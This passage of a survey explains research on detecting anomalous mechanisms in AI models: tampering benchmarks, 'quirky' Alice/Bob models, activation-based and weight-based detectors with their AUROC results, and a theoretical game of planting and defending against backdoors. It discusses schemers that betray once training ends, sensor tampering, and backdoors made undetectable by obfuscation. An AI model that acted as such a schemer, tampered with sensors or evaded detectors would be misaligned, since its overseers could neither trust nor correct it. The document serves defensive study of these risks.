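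Interpretability researchers also disagree about how hard large networks are to understand. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, proposes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing of concepts to flaws in early networks and weak tools for studying them. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data.

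If Cammarata is right, one common reason for pessimism about large networks is much weaker than it seemed. But understanding individual neurons does not by itself provide the estimates ARC wants. In the 432-parameter network, for example, knowing what five neurons do was not enough to calculate the network's accuracy.

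## Experiments with anomaly detectors on language models

Researchers have no heuristic explanations of large language models, so they have tested anomaly detectors on these models using simpler substitutes. Most of these detectors summarise a model's activations on trusted inputs and flag new inputs whose activations look different. Others estimate how much each internal part contributes to an answer. The experiments test whether such statistics can detect when a model uses a different mechanism. None of the detectors derives the model's behaviour from its weights, so the experiments do not test ARC's plan.

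Researchers usually report results as an AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen anomalous input a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

### The measurement tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) includes an early benchmark based on the diamond in the vault. It uses templates for short Python programs in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that starts with a diamond inside. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault's contents. In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but a rock passes the hardness check and the protector has rewritten the code behind the other two checks.

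A language model learns to predict the measurements, including the false ones. Researchers then try to use the model to distinguish programs that keep the diamond from programs that only appear to keep it. They can trust the measurements only on a set of simpler programs that contain no tampering.

One of the better techniques trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to recognise programs whose measurements disagree. Disagreement suggests that somebody tampered with some sensors and missed others, and the probe may also detect successful tampering if it looks similar inside the model. ARC's proposal about deleting half of a plan also relies on incomplete tampering making measurements disagree.

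Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the vault programs. Roger and colleagues built three other datasets. On stories about an AI that may fake its profits, the disagreement probe did best but was far from perfect. On code that passes its tests but may still be wrong, no technique closed much of the gap between the baselines and a probe trained on the correct answers.

### Alice and Bob

Later experiments dropped the sensors and gave one model two ways of answering the same question. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained existing language models further on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it named Bob. Some of Bob's rules are:

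- A sum is right if its first digit is one too high, so 12 + 14 = 36.
- A city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.
- One sentence contradicts another if it contains a word such as "not" or "never".
- A review is positive if it contains a word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

Alice places a city in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies north of the equator, while Bob does so if it lies east of Greenwich. Bob is often right. Both give the correct answer for Paris, but for different reasons, which is the kind of case mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for. They disagree about New York because it lies west of Greenwich.

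Mallen and colleagues fitted their detectors only to Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set, and tested them on hard questions from both characters. This imitates cases where people can check a model's work only on easy problems. The best detectors had an average AUROC of 0.95.

Probes on the same models test the more direct approach to eliciting latent knowledge, reading the correct answer from the activations. The best probe, trained on Alice's easy questions, had an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. For comparison, a probe trained with correct labels had 0.87 on Alice's hard questions, and one trained to predict Bob's answers had 0.53 on Bob's hard questions. The models therefore kept much of the information about the right answer while giving Bob's.

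The detection test was flawed because a detector could succeed just by noticing whether the prompt contained the name Alice. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 names for characters who answer like Alice and 16 for characters who answer like Bob. They trained a separate copy of each of two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each dataset. The trusted examples used four of the Alice names, and the test used the other twelve along with twelve Bob names, so none of the test names had appeared in the trusted examples.

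With the new names, detection on Mistral got worse or stayed about the same on every dataset except modular addition, and on many it got much worse. Johnston and colleagues took this as support for their suspicion about the names.

The change may not have fully removed the problem. The language model was trained on names from both groups, so its activations may reflect which group a name belongs to even when that makes no difference to the answer. On modular addition, Mistral failed to learn Bob's rule properly, yet several detectors still separated the two groups almost perfectly. They must have picked up something other than a difference in how the model answered.

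### Distance from normal activations

The simplest detector uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far a new input's activations are from their average on trusted data. If x is the vector of activations, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the activations on trusted data, the distance is √((x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)). The same deviation gives a larger distance in directions where the trusted data vary less.

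Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2.8 from the average. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a point (a, b) is (a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore 2.1 for (2, 2) but 8.9 for (2, −2), where one activation is above average and the other is below.

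A second way of scoring, the local outlier factor, compares how far a new input is from its nearest trusted neighbours with how far those neighbours are from their own. Because it doesn't rely on a single average, it suits trusted data that form several clusters, where a point halfway between two clusters may be close to the overall average but far from every example.

Neither score accounts for how the activations affect the model's output. A harmless change of topic could shift the activations a lot, while a small change in a decisive activation could reverse the model's answer.

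### Attribution patching and sparse autoencoders

Attribution patching estimates how much each part of the model contributes by estimating how the final answer would change if that part had produced its average output instead of its actual output. Running the model again for every part would be slow, so the method multiplies the change in the part's output by the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in that output on the answer.

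For example, suppose a part's output is 3 on one input but averages 1, and each unit of output raises the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" by 0.5. Replacing 3 with 1 should lower that preference by about 1. Johnston and colleagues made this estimate for every attention head, a unit that moves information between words in a transformer. They then applied the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor to the list of estimated effects. If the model uses different heads for Bob's rule than for Alice's, the list should look unusual even when the answer is the same.

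A variant called probe shift estimates how much a change to the network would reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's answer.

They also tried sparse autoencoders on Llama. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. One score counts the features that are active on a new input but were never active on the trusted data. This count resembles the ε rule, which flags inputs that depend on a reason missing from the explanation, more than the other scores do. But a feature is only a recurring pattern in the activations, and the count doesn't show whether it affected the answer.

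### Single inputs and batches

All the scores described so far can be calculated for one input at a time. Johnston and colleagues call this the online setting and compare it to a high-stakes problem in which a detector must catch bad behaviour the first time it occurs. In their offline setting, the detector also has the whole batch of test inputs, without labels showing which are anomalous, which is more like reviewing past behaviour to reduce how often a fault recurs.

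Their best batch method, quantum entropy, rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then looks for directions in which the test batch varies more than the trusted data. Its score is a compromise between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the distance along the direction with the most excess variation.

An idealised example shows why this can help. Suppose trusted activations vary independently in 100 directions, each with variance 1, and Bob's rule shifts them by 4 in one direction. For a normal input, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The shift adds only 16 on average, so the noise in the other 99 directions largely hides it, and the AUROC is about 0.77. A detector that used only the shifted direction would have an AUROC above 0.99.

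A batch can reveal that direction. If half the inputs follow Bob's rule, the variance along it rises from 1 to 5 and stands out. If only one input in 10,000 does, the variance rises to about 1.002, and the batch hardly helps. The advantage also depends on the anomalies having something in common. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that did much of this work, pointed out that the batch setting may be no easier if every anomaly is of a new type. Bob has only one rule per dataset, which favours batch methods.

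### Results on Mistral and Llama

Quantum entropy had the highest average AUROC on both models. The table gives averages across datasets after combining the scores from different layers.

| Features | Score | Setting | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Quantum entropy | Batch | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | Single input | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | Single input | 0.816 | 0.741 |
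| Attribution patching | Local outlier factor | Single input | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | Single input | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Count of new features | Single input | Not tested | 0.737 |

Two other methods did poorly on Mistral. A probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements averaged 0.642. Rephrasing the question and measuring how much the answer changed gave 0.506, which is no better than guessing.

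The results behind these averages differ greatly between datasets. In the next table, "batch" means quantum entropy and "single" means the local outlier factor, both applied to activations.

| Dataset | Mistral, batch | Mistral, single | Llama, batch | Llama, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (average) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Population of a city | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
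| Sentiment of a review | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Contradiction between sentences | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.57 |

The batch method's average score of 0.791 on Llama combines perfect scores on five arithmetic datasets with an average of 0.58 on the other five. Only the sentiment score, 0.79, is close to the overall average.

The science questions are a partly unfair test. By accident, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the trusted examples and "false" for over 99% of the test examples. A detector that had almost always seen the model answer "true" could easily mistake a normal "false" for an anomaly. The population questions had the same flaw, but quantum entropy still got a perfect score on them with Mistral, so this kind of reversal does not always prevent detection.

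On Mistral, quantum entropy did nearly as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer (0.926) as when they would disagree (0.964). This is encouraging because a detector that only recognised wrong answers would be little use when the output looks normal. We would also expect this result from a detector that recognises which group a name belongs to.

### No consistent gain from looking at mechanisms

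EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the group's mechanistic methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations. The group had hoped that the effects estimated by attribution patching would reveal more than raw activations. In its tests on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had the best average for single inputs, 0.87. The best methods based on attribution patching reached about 0.85, and combining the two kinds of feature did not significantly improve the results.

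On Mistral, attribution patching and probe shift both average 0.84 across the nine datasets that the activation averages also cover, just below the 0.85 of the local outlier factor on activations. The two methods appear slightly ahead in the later averages from Johnston and colleagues, but those include a squaring dataset, on which all methods tend to do well, and the activation averages do not.

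Attribution patching had one clear success, on contradictions between sentences, where its AUROC with Mistral was 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the same score on activations. The effects of the heads evidently carried information there that simple statistics of the activations did not capture. Detectors based on activations also agreed more with each other than with attribution patching. Across datasets and layers, the results of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.60 with those of attribution patching, but at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor. They correlated at 0.99 with those of the count of new sparse autoencoder features, so rewriting the activations as features hardly changed which cases were easy.

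EleutherAI also found a sign that it was applying its attribution methods to the wrong parts of the model. The researchers took pairs of prompts that differed only in the character and swapped activations between them. On several datasets, a connection between two late layers had a large effect on whether the model answered like Alice or like Bob. Neither layer was an attention layer, so estimating the effects of attention heads could not have revealed this. The swap requires known examples of Bob's behaviour, so it cannot serve as a detector, but the result suggests that a better choice of which parts of the model to analyse might improve one.

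### Why Llama was harder

EleutherAI tried out methods on Mistral and then checked them on Llama, which it had held out for that purpose. The Llama results are therefore the better guide to how the methods would do on a new model, and those results were much worse on tasks other than arithmetic.

Part of the reason is that Llama learned Bob's rules less thoroughly, so it barely had the mechanism that the detectors were supposed to find. The model was less confident in its answers, and on Bob's prompts it still gave considerable weight to the correct one. On the hemisphere, contradiction and science questions, at least one of the two characters did not behave as intended.

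On population and sentiment, however, Llama did learn to answer differently for the two groups, but detection was still poor. The best method in the table had an AUROC of 0.58 on population. The results on these two datasets are the strongest evidence against the detectors, and EleutherAI concluded that models could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that EleutherAI's methods would not reliably detect.

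Johnston and colleagues found that a ratio computed from the activations was a good predictor of how well a detector did. The ratio is the squared distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, divided by the total variance. In the example with 100 directions, it is 16/104, or about 0.15. The researchers report that no detector did well at ratios below 0.01, and few did badly above 0.1. Llama generally had lower ratios than Mistral.

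This explains the failures but doesn't show how to avoid them. A developer could not use the ratio to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires knowing which inputs are Bob's. The result also shows that a model can follow a different rule while its average activations barely change. A method that traced how the model reaches its answer might still detect the difference, but the estimated effects of attention heads were not enough to detect it on population.

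Neither sparse autoencoders nor normalising flows (networks that reshape the distribution of activations into a simpler one) improved on the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI then gave the work lower priority, but said it might return to the problem if it had a significantly new approach.

### What an AUROC means in false alarms

An AUROC compares one anomalous input with one normal input, but in use nearly all inputs would be normal. Suppose one input in 10,000 is anomalous, so a million inputs include 100 anomalies. The number of false alarms depends on the threshold the developer sets, which the AUROC does not determine. The figures below assume that the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread.

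| AUROC | False alarms if the detector catches 90 of the 100 anomalies | Anomalies caught if 1% of normal inputs raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.791 (quantum entropy on Llama) | 554,000 | 12 |
| 0.936 (quantum entropy on Mistral) | 192,000 | 43 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 98 |

At Mistral's average AUROC, catching 90 anomalies would require investigating more than 2,000 harmless inputs for each anomaly caught. A threshold that flags 1% of normal inputs would still produce about 10,000 false alarms and miss more than half the anomalies. Even an AUROC of 0.999 gives about 11 false alarms for every anomaly caught, though that might be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a second check that takes little effort.

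The calculation favors quantum entropy because it assumes the method would keep its AUROC when anomalies are this rare. Johnston and colleagues do not claim this, and the example with 100 directions suggests that the method would lose much of its advantage.

Setting the threshold is also difficult. A developer could choose one that flags 1% of the trusted examples, but those are easy questions, and hard ones may produce different activations even when the model answers normally. The true rate of false alarms could then be far above 1%. AUROC doesn't measure this problem because both groups in the test consist of hard questions. Mallen and colleagues acknowledged that this might make it hard to choose a threshold.

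Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors may be useful for low-stakes tasks such as discarding suspicious training examples. There, a false alarm means losing one example, and a missed anomaly does limited damage. They thought high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

### Changing the weights instead of reading the activations

In 2026, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* introduced a detector that does not look at activations. It changes the model's weights slightly and checks whether a new input is affected in the same way as trusted ones:

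1. Make about 1,000 slightly altered versions of the model through small random changes that keep the weights close to their trained values and performance on ordinary data good.
2. For each version, record the loss on every trusted input and on the new one. For the new input, the loss measures how far the altered model departs from the original model's answer.
3. Calculate how closely the new input's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted inputs. A low average correlation indicates an anomaly.

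Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but a backdoor also makes it output "aeroplane" whenever a checkerboard appears. A change that damages the part that recognises wings will raise the loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes, but will have little effect on a picture that gets the same label because of the checkerboard.

The argument for this approach is that a hidden mechanism has to leave ordinary performance intact, so it should depend mostly on directions in weight space that hardly matter for ordinary inputs. In a small image classifier with about 12,500 weights, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the sensitivity to weight changes on normal images, compared with 1,605 on images containing the backdoor trigger. The argument fits a backdoor added to a working model. It less clearly fits a schemer that uses the same reasoning to cooperate and to betray,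 since that reasoning would matter for ordinary inputs too.

The method did well on backdoored language models. In one test, Gemma 2 2B responded with hostility if a short biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer. The method had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.76 for the best alternative. On a backdoor with a fixed trigger phrase in Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.99 at every stage of training, while the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.79 to 0.97 as the model learned the backdoor more thoroughly.

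The evidence from quirky models is weaker. A version of the method that uses the whole test batch perfectly separated Alice from Bob on addition. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and simple detectors in the study by Johnston and colleagues had already scored perfectly on addition with harder questions and unfamiliar names. A more informative test would use population or sentiment questions on Llama, where there was a different rule that the earlier detectors could not reliably find.

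The near-perfect scores are also weak evidence that false alarms are very rare, because the language model tests used at most 313 normal inputs. A detector that raised no false alarms on 313 normal inputs could still raise them on about 1% of normal inputs overall, or 10,000 in a million.

Like the ε rule, the method depends on trusted examples in which the bad mechanism is rare. When 5% of the trusted images for one classifier contained the backdoor's trigger, the AUROC of the averaging method fell from 0.98 to 0.93.

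The method is slow because it runs every altered version of the model on each input. With Gemma, it took about 12 seconds per input on a high-end processor, compared with about a tenth of a second for detectors based on activations. A million inputs would take one processor about 139 days. The paper proposes using a faster detector first and checking only the inputs it flags. If the faster detector had an AUROC of 0.936 and a threshold that caught 90% of anomalies, it would flag about 192,000 of the million inputs. Checking those would take about 27 days and would miss the 10% of anomalies that the first detector didn't flag.

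## Adversarially chosen inputs and networks

The quirky-model experiments did not test detectors against an adversary. Bob's rules were faulty, but nobody chose them to be hard to detect. An adversary could search for inputs that a detector misses, or build a network with a fault that no efficient detector can find.

### Primes and Carmichael numbers

Christiano's hardest example of the problem with adversarially chosen inputs is the Fermat test. A number n passes the test for a given a if a^n and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Primes pass for every a, but so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers.

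A number n passes for every a if no prime factor of n is repeated and, for every prime p that divides n, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime meets both conditions trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. The smallest Carmichael number, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, happens to meet them because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. The first condition is necessary too. The number 9 meets the second, since its only prime factor is 3 and 2 divides 8, but it fails the test because 2^9 = 512 leaves a remainder of 8, not 2, when divided by 9.

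The conditions work because a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, unless p divides a. If p − 1 divides 560, then a^560 also leaves 1, so a^561 leaves the same remainder as a. This happens with all three prime factors of 561 (3, 11 and 17), so the test fails to reveal that 561 has factors.

There are 50,847,534 primes and 646 Carmichael numbers below a billion, so a random number in that range that passes the Fermat test for every a is a Carmichael number about once in 79,000 times. But suppose a search looks for a number that passes and also has some property P, which holds for one in a million of the primes and half of the Carmichael numbers. About 51 primes and 323 Carmichael numbers qualify, so the search will find a Carmichael number about 86% of the time.

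Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses this as a model of sensor tampering. In the vault, the predictor's forecast that the camera will show a diamond corresponds to passing the test, a safe diamond to a prime, and a successful deception to a Carmichael number. Property P is whatever makes a plan practical. If few practical plans protect the diamond and many corrupt the camera, a planner that keeps any plan with a good forecast will probably corrupt the camera.

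In this scenario, nothing inside the predictor distinguishes the two cases, just as the Fermat test never computes whether n is prime. Even if training had made the predictor perfectly honest, it could not report the tampering. Christiano finds the situation extremely weird and accepts that some people would not call it an alignment failure, since the AI in some sense doesn't know what it is doing. He still wants to prevent it, because the AI could competently disempower people without knowing it, and because "know" is too vague to settle the matter.

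### Whether a test exists and whether anyone can derive it

Several efficient algorithms can tell primes from Carmichael numbers, without which the example would be a disaster for mechanistic anomaly detection. One of them, the Rabin–Miller test, uses the fact that 1 and −1 are the only square roots of 1 modulo an odd prime. Modulo the Carmichael number 561, both 2^560 and 2^280 equal 1, but 2^140 equals 67. Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is an extra square root of 1, so 561 cannot be prime.

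Another test replaces the number a with an expression, a + X. When n is prime, every middle term of (a + X)^n is a multiple of n, so only the first and last terms remain if we ignore multiples of n. For example, (1 + X)³ = 1 + 3X + 3X² + X³, which reduces to 1 + X³. With 4, an extra term remains, because (1 + X)⁴ contains 6X², and 6 is not a multiple of 4. A randomised version of the test keeps the expression short by treating a small power of X as 1.

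Christiano knows of similar cases elsewhere. The determinant of a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. It is zero for the rows (0, 2) and (0, 4) because both products contain a zero, and for the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) because two nonzero products cancel. One can tell these cases apart by replacing the nonzero entries with random numbers and recalculating. The first determinant will still be zero, and the second almost certainly won't be.

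Benton pointed out in *All of Joe Benton's Comments + Replies* that "we can distinguish the mechanisms" has two possible meanings. The first is that, for a given model, some efficient algorithm can identify the mechanism at work on an input. The second is that a general procedure can produce such an algorithm from the model. For the Fermat test, number theory provides the algorithm, but nobody has a general procedure that would have produced it.

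A detector for neural networks needs something close to the general procedure, because nobody will have decades to study each network the way mathematicians studied primes. People knew the Fermat test long before they found the stronger tests in the 1970s. An automatic method for strengthening the Fermat test would have to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano calls "a tall order".

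Christiano does not expect a procedure to work from the model alone, since somebody could have scrambled the model's code. He would accept one that also receives some advice, as long as the advice is no harder to learn than the model was. For the Fermat test, the advice might identify which parts of the calculation to randomise. If that took fewer parameters than the test itself, training might find the stronger test about as easily as it found the weak one. He thinks this could work for the test with a + X, though even short advice might be hard for gradient descent to find.

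He put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. He considered the lack of a counterexample weak evidence, because a claim about every possible circuit would have consequences throughout mathematics.

If the claim is false, interpretability would have the same problem as anomaly detection and attempts to train an honest reporter, because a person who understood every step of the Fermat test would still not learn from it whether 561 is prime.

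### A failure of capability

One commenter on Christiano's post thought the example described a lack of capability. In this view, an AI trained without Carmichael numbers cannot be expected to recognise them, any more than it could recognise tampering by some unknown force. The ordinary remedy would be to catch a case, add it to the data and train again.

Christiano agreed about tampering that the AI cannot foresee. It doesn't worry him, because an AI will not choose a plan for an effect it cannot predict. He is concerned about tampering that the predictor forecasts correctly, using the same reasoning that makes it accurate in training. Someone who has only the Fermat test can predict that 561 will pass, and that prediction is enough to search for numbers that pass. The AI can likewise find a deception without being capable enough to recognise it as one.

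Collecting more data also requires someone to notice the deception. With primes, anyone can confirm that a supposed prime is composite by multiplying its factors. But a successful deception in the vault leaves every sensor reading normal, so nobody would know to label it.

The commenter still doubted that any realistic model could work this way, because a simulation of the physical world traces causes, and tampering has different causes from honest protection. Christiano agreed that such a model sounds bizarre and thought it should be possible to rule it out or confirm it, but nobody has done either.

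The Alignment Research Center's post also considers what to do if some mechanisms really are indistinguishable. One option is to add so many sensors that deceiving them is harder than guarding the diamond. Christiano thinks other AI systems could help build and check the sensors, but dislikes relying on them because a successful rebellion could erase what the sensors recorded. He also finds it frightening to depend on a balance of physical power against AI systems that would tamper if they could.

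Another option is to make the sensors just robust enough that no plan defeats them by accident. A planner would then have to tamper deliberately, and whatever it used to do so might also help detect the tampering. The Fermat example does not easily carry over to this case, which gives some hope that this case is different. However, a planner might learn to propose plans that work without distinguishing why they work.

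### Adversarial images

The closest experiment on neural networks used adversarial images, which are altered slightly so that an image classifier mislabels them. EleutherAI tried to detect them using the Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's activations and got an AUROC of around 0.8, depending on the layer. The group called adversarial images "relatively easy to detect" with off-the-shelf techniques.

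If the scores of normal and altered images follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.8 that flags 1% of normal images will catch only about 13% of the altered ones. Detection also depends on the classifier. On one built to resist such alterations, the Mahalanobis distance did no better than chance, and a method based on attribution patching did only marginally better.

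The more serious limitation is that the images were made to fool only the classifier. EleutherAI did not test whether someone could alter an image to fool both the classifier and the detector. In other work, detectors that use activations have failed against inputs optimised to evade them.

### The backdoor detection game

An adversary who shapes the network has more freedom than one who can only choose inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this case as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game take a string of n bits and output 0 or 1. They all belong to a known class F, such as the decision trees below a certain size. The attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance, and play goes as follows:

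1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs, D, and an original function f from F.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It has to disagree with f on the trigger but may disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

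The defender sees a complete description of the function, equivalent to a network's weights, and can look at its outputs on random inputs from D. The defender doesn't have the other function to compare it with, and would win half the time by guessing randomly.

The defender gets an input to examine because detecting a backdoor may be hopeless without one. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. For some simple kinds of network, and under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from one trained normally, even with all the weights and the training data.

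The defender may be able to detect the backdoor only because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, he could take two equally ordinary functions that differ on a single input and use that input as the trigger. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the backdoored one.

The order of the moves matters for the same reason. Suppose the attacker saw the trigger before choosing f, and F consisted of functions that output 1 on exactly one input. He could choose the f that outputs 1 on the trigger, then create f* by moving the 1 to a random place, which would remove a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see a function with a 1 somewhere and an unrelated input, and could only guess which function it was.

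### A defender with unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited time, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and the VC dimension of F. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of a class of functions is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. For example, functions of a single number that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have VC dimension 1. They can produce either answer on one input, but on two inputs they can never output 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger.

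Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best strategy loses with a probability roughly proportional to dε, up to a maximum of one half, where d is the VC dimension. The defender can therefore win almost every game if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

To see why the attacker does well when ε is about 1/d, suppose F contains every pattern of answers on some d inputs, and D picks each of those inputs with equal probability. The attacker picks a random pattern as f and reverses its answer on the trigger. The result is another random pattern, as likely as the first.

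When ε is much smaller, f* has to be a strange function, and the defender can exploit this by training a replacement:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the answers of the function under suspicion.
2. Train a new function from F on those examples and see what it predicts for the given input.
3. Repeat with fresh examples many times and take a majority vote.
4. Raise the alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspicious function.

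Suppose d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million. Each replacement trains on about 200,000 examples, which have at most a 20% chance of including an input where f and f* differ. A replacement trained without such an input has in effect learned from f, and the best learning method then mispredicts at most 0.5% of the time (1,000/200,000). With enough votes, the defender provably loses at most about 1.5% of games.

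ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies this to schemers. The original function stands for a model that really cooperates, the backdoored function for a schemer, and the trigger for a sign that training is over. The VC dimension of a neural network is similar to its number of parameters. If a schemer with a billion parameters differed from a cooperative model on much more than one input in a billion, the two would disagree many times during training, and training would probably correct the schemer. This assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. So ε should be small enough for the theorem to favour the defender.

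But ARC doubts that retraining, the winning strategy in the game, would work on a schemer. It works in the game because a random trigger is unlikely to appear among the examples and the replacement has no reason to share the backdoor. A schemer's trigger comes from its own reasoning about whether it is in training. If training produced one schemer, training a replacement from scratch may produce another, and a majority vote among such replacements would choose the betrayal.

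Christiano and colleagues give another defence, which averages over functions close to the suspicious one instead of retraining. It does almost as well as retraining in the game and shows slightly more promise outside it. But it also assumes that the normal function is more typical than the suspicious one, and scheming might be the more typical way to score well in training.

### A defender with limited time

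The best learning method in the proof takes exponential time, so it is impractical for large problems. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider defenders limited to polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of n and of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted chance of losing. They call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ whenever ε is below some polynomially small limit.

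Any class of functions that is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable. A class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random examples of any function in the class to produce, with high probability, a close approximation to that function. The defender can replace the slow algorithm with this one and vote as before.

A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. For instance, in a large collection of random functions, any two disagree on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore has no valid f* to choose, and the defender wins without doing anything, although nobody could learn such functions efficiently from examples. A second version allows each function one exception, written into its description. The attacker can now insert a backdoor, but the defender only has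 to check whether the input is the exception. Both classes are artificial, and the researchers knew of no natural class with this property.

#### The depth of a decision tree

The defence closest to a heuristic explanation uses a decision tree, which reads one bit of the input at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf marked 0 or 1. A uniformly random input reaches a particular leaf at depth k with probability 2^−k. The defender follows the given input down the tree and raises the alarm if the leaf is unusually deep.

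Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is 10^−12, or about 2^−40. Let the trigger reach a leaf at depth j in the original tree and one at depth k in the backdoored tree. The trees disagree on every input that follows the same two paths. Those paths fix at most j + k bits, so the trees disagree on at least a fraction 2^−(j+k) of inputs. For them to disagree on no more than a fraction ε, j + k must be at least 40.

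A random input has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching depth 20 or more in a tree with 1,000 leaves. The trigger is random with respect to the original tree, so j is almost certainly below 20 and k is above it. A defender who flags depths of 20 or more will catch the trigger at least 99.9% of the time and hardly ever raise a false alarm. This takes a single pass through the tree, which is faster than any learning algorithm could be.

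Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computed its answer. In its research overview, ARC treats mechanistic defences as the counterpart of heuristic explanations. Mechanistic defences could also transfer better to schemers than retraining, because a defence that detects the step where a model concludes it is no longer in training doesn't depend on a random trigger.

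The same idea fails for slightly richer functions if the defender looks at one step at a time. Thomas Read found an example with Boolean formulas, which combine bits with AND and OR. For four bits, the original formula is x₄x₃, which outputs 1 if both bits are 1. The backdoored one is

((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃

where ∨ means OR and letters side by side mean AND. The two differ only on the input 1110. In the version with n bits, they differ on one input in 2^n, but every gate in the backdoored formula receives every possible combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. No single gate does anything unusual on the trigger.

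Rewriting the formula as x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃ reveals the backdoor. The new term x₁x₂x₃ is 1 only when the first three bits are all 1, and with n bits the corresponding term is 1 on only one input in 2^(n−1). A detector would thus have to find the right way to rewrite a formula before it could detect anything unusual. It is an open question whether an efficient defence exists for formulas of this kind in general.

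### Obfuscation

An efficient defence is impossible for general circuits under the cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles a circuit without changing its behaviour. If two circuits of the same size behave identically, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which of them a scrambled version came from.

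The attack uses a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key K. One-way functions make it possible to build such a function with a key that can be "punctured" at a chosen input. The punctured key gives the right output everywhere else but provides no usable information about the output at that input. Consider three circuits:

- Circuit A computes the function with the full key.
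- Circuit B uses a key punctured at the trigger and has the correct output for the trigger written into it.
- Circuit C is the same as B, except that the output written into it for the trigger is wrong.

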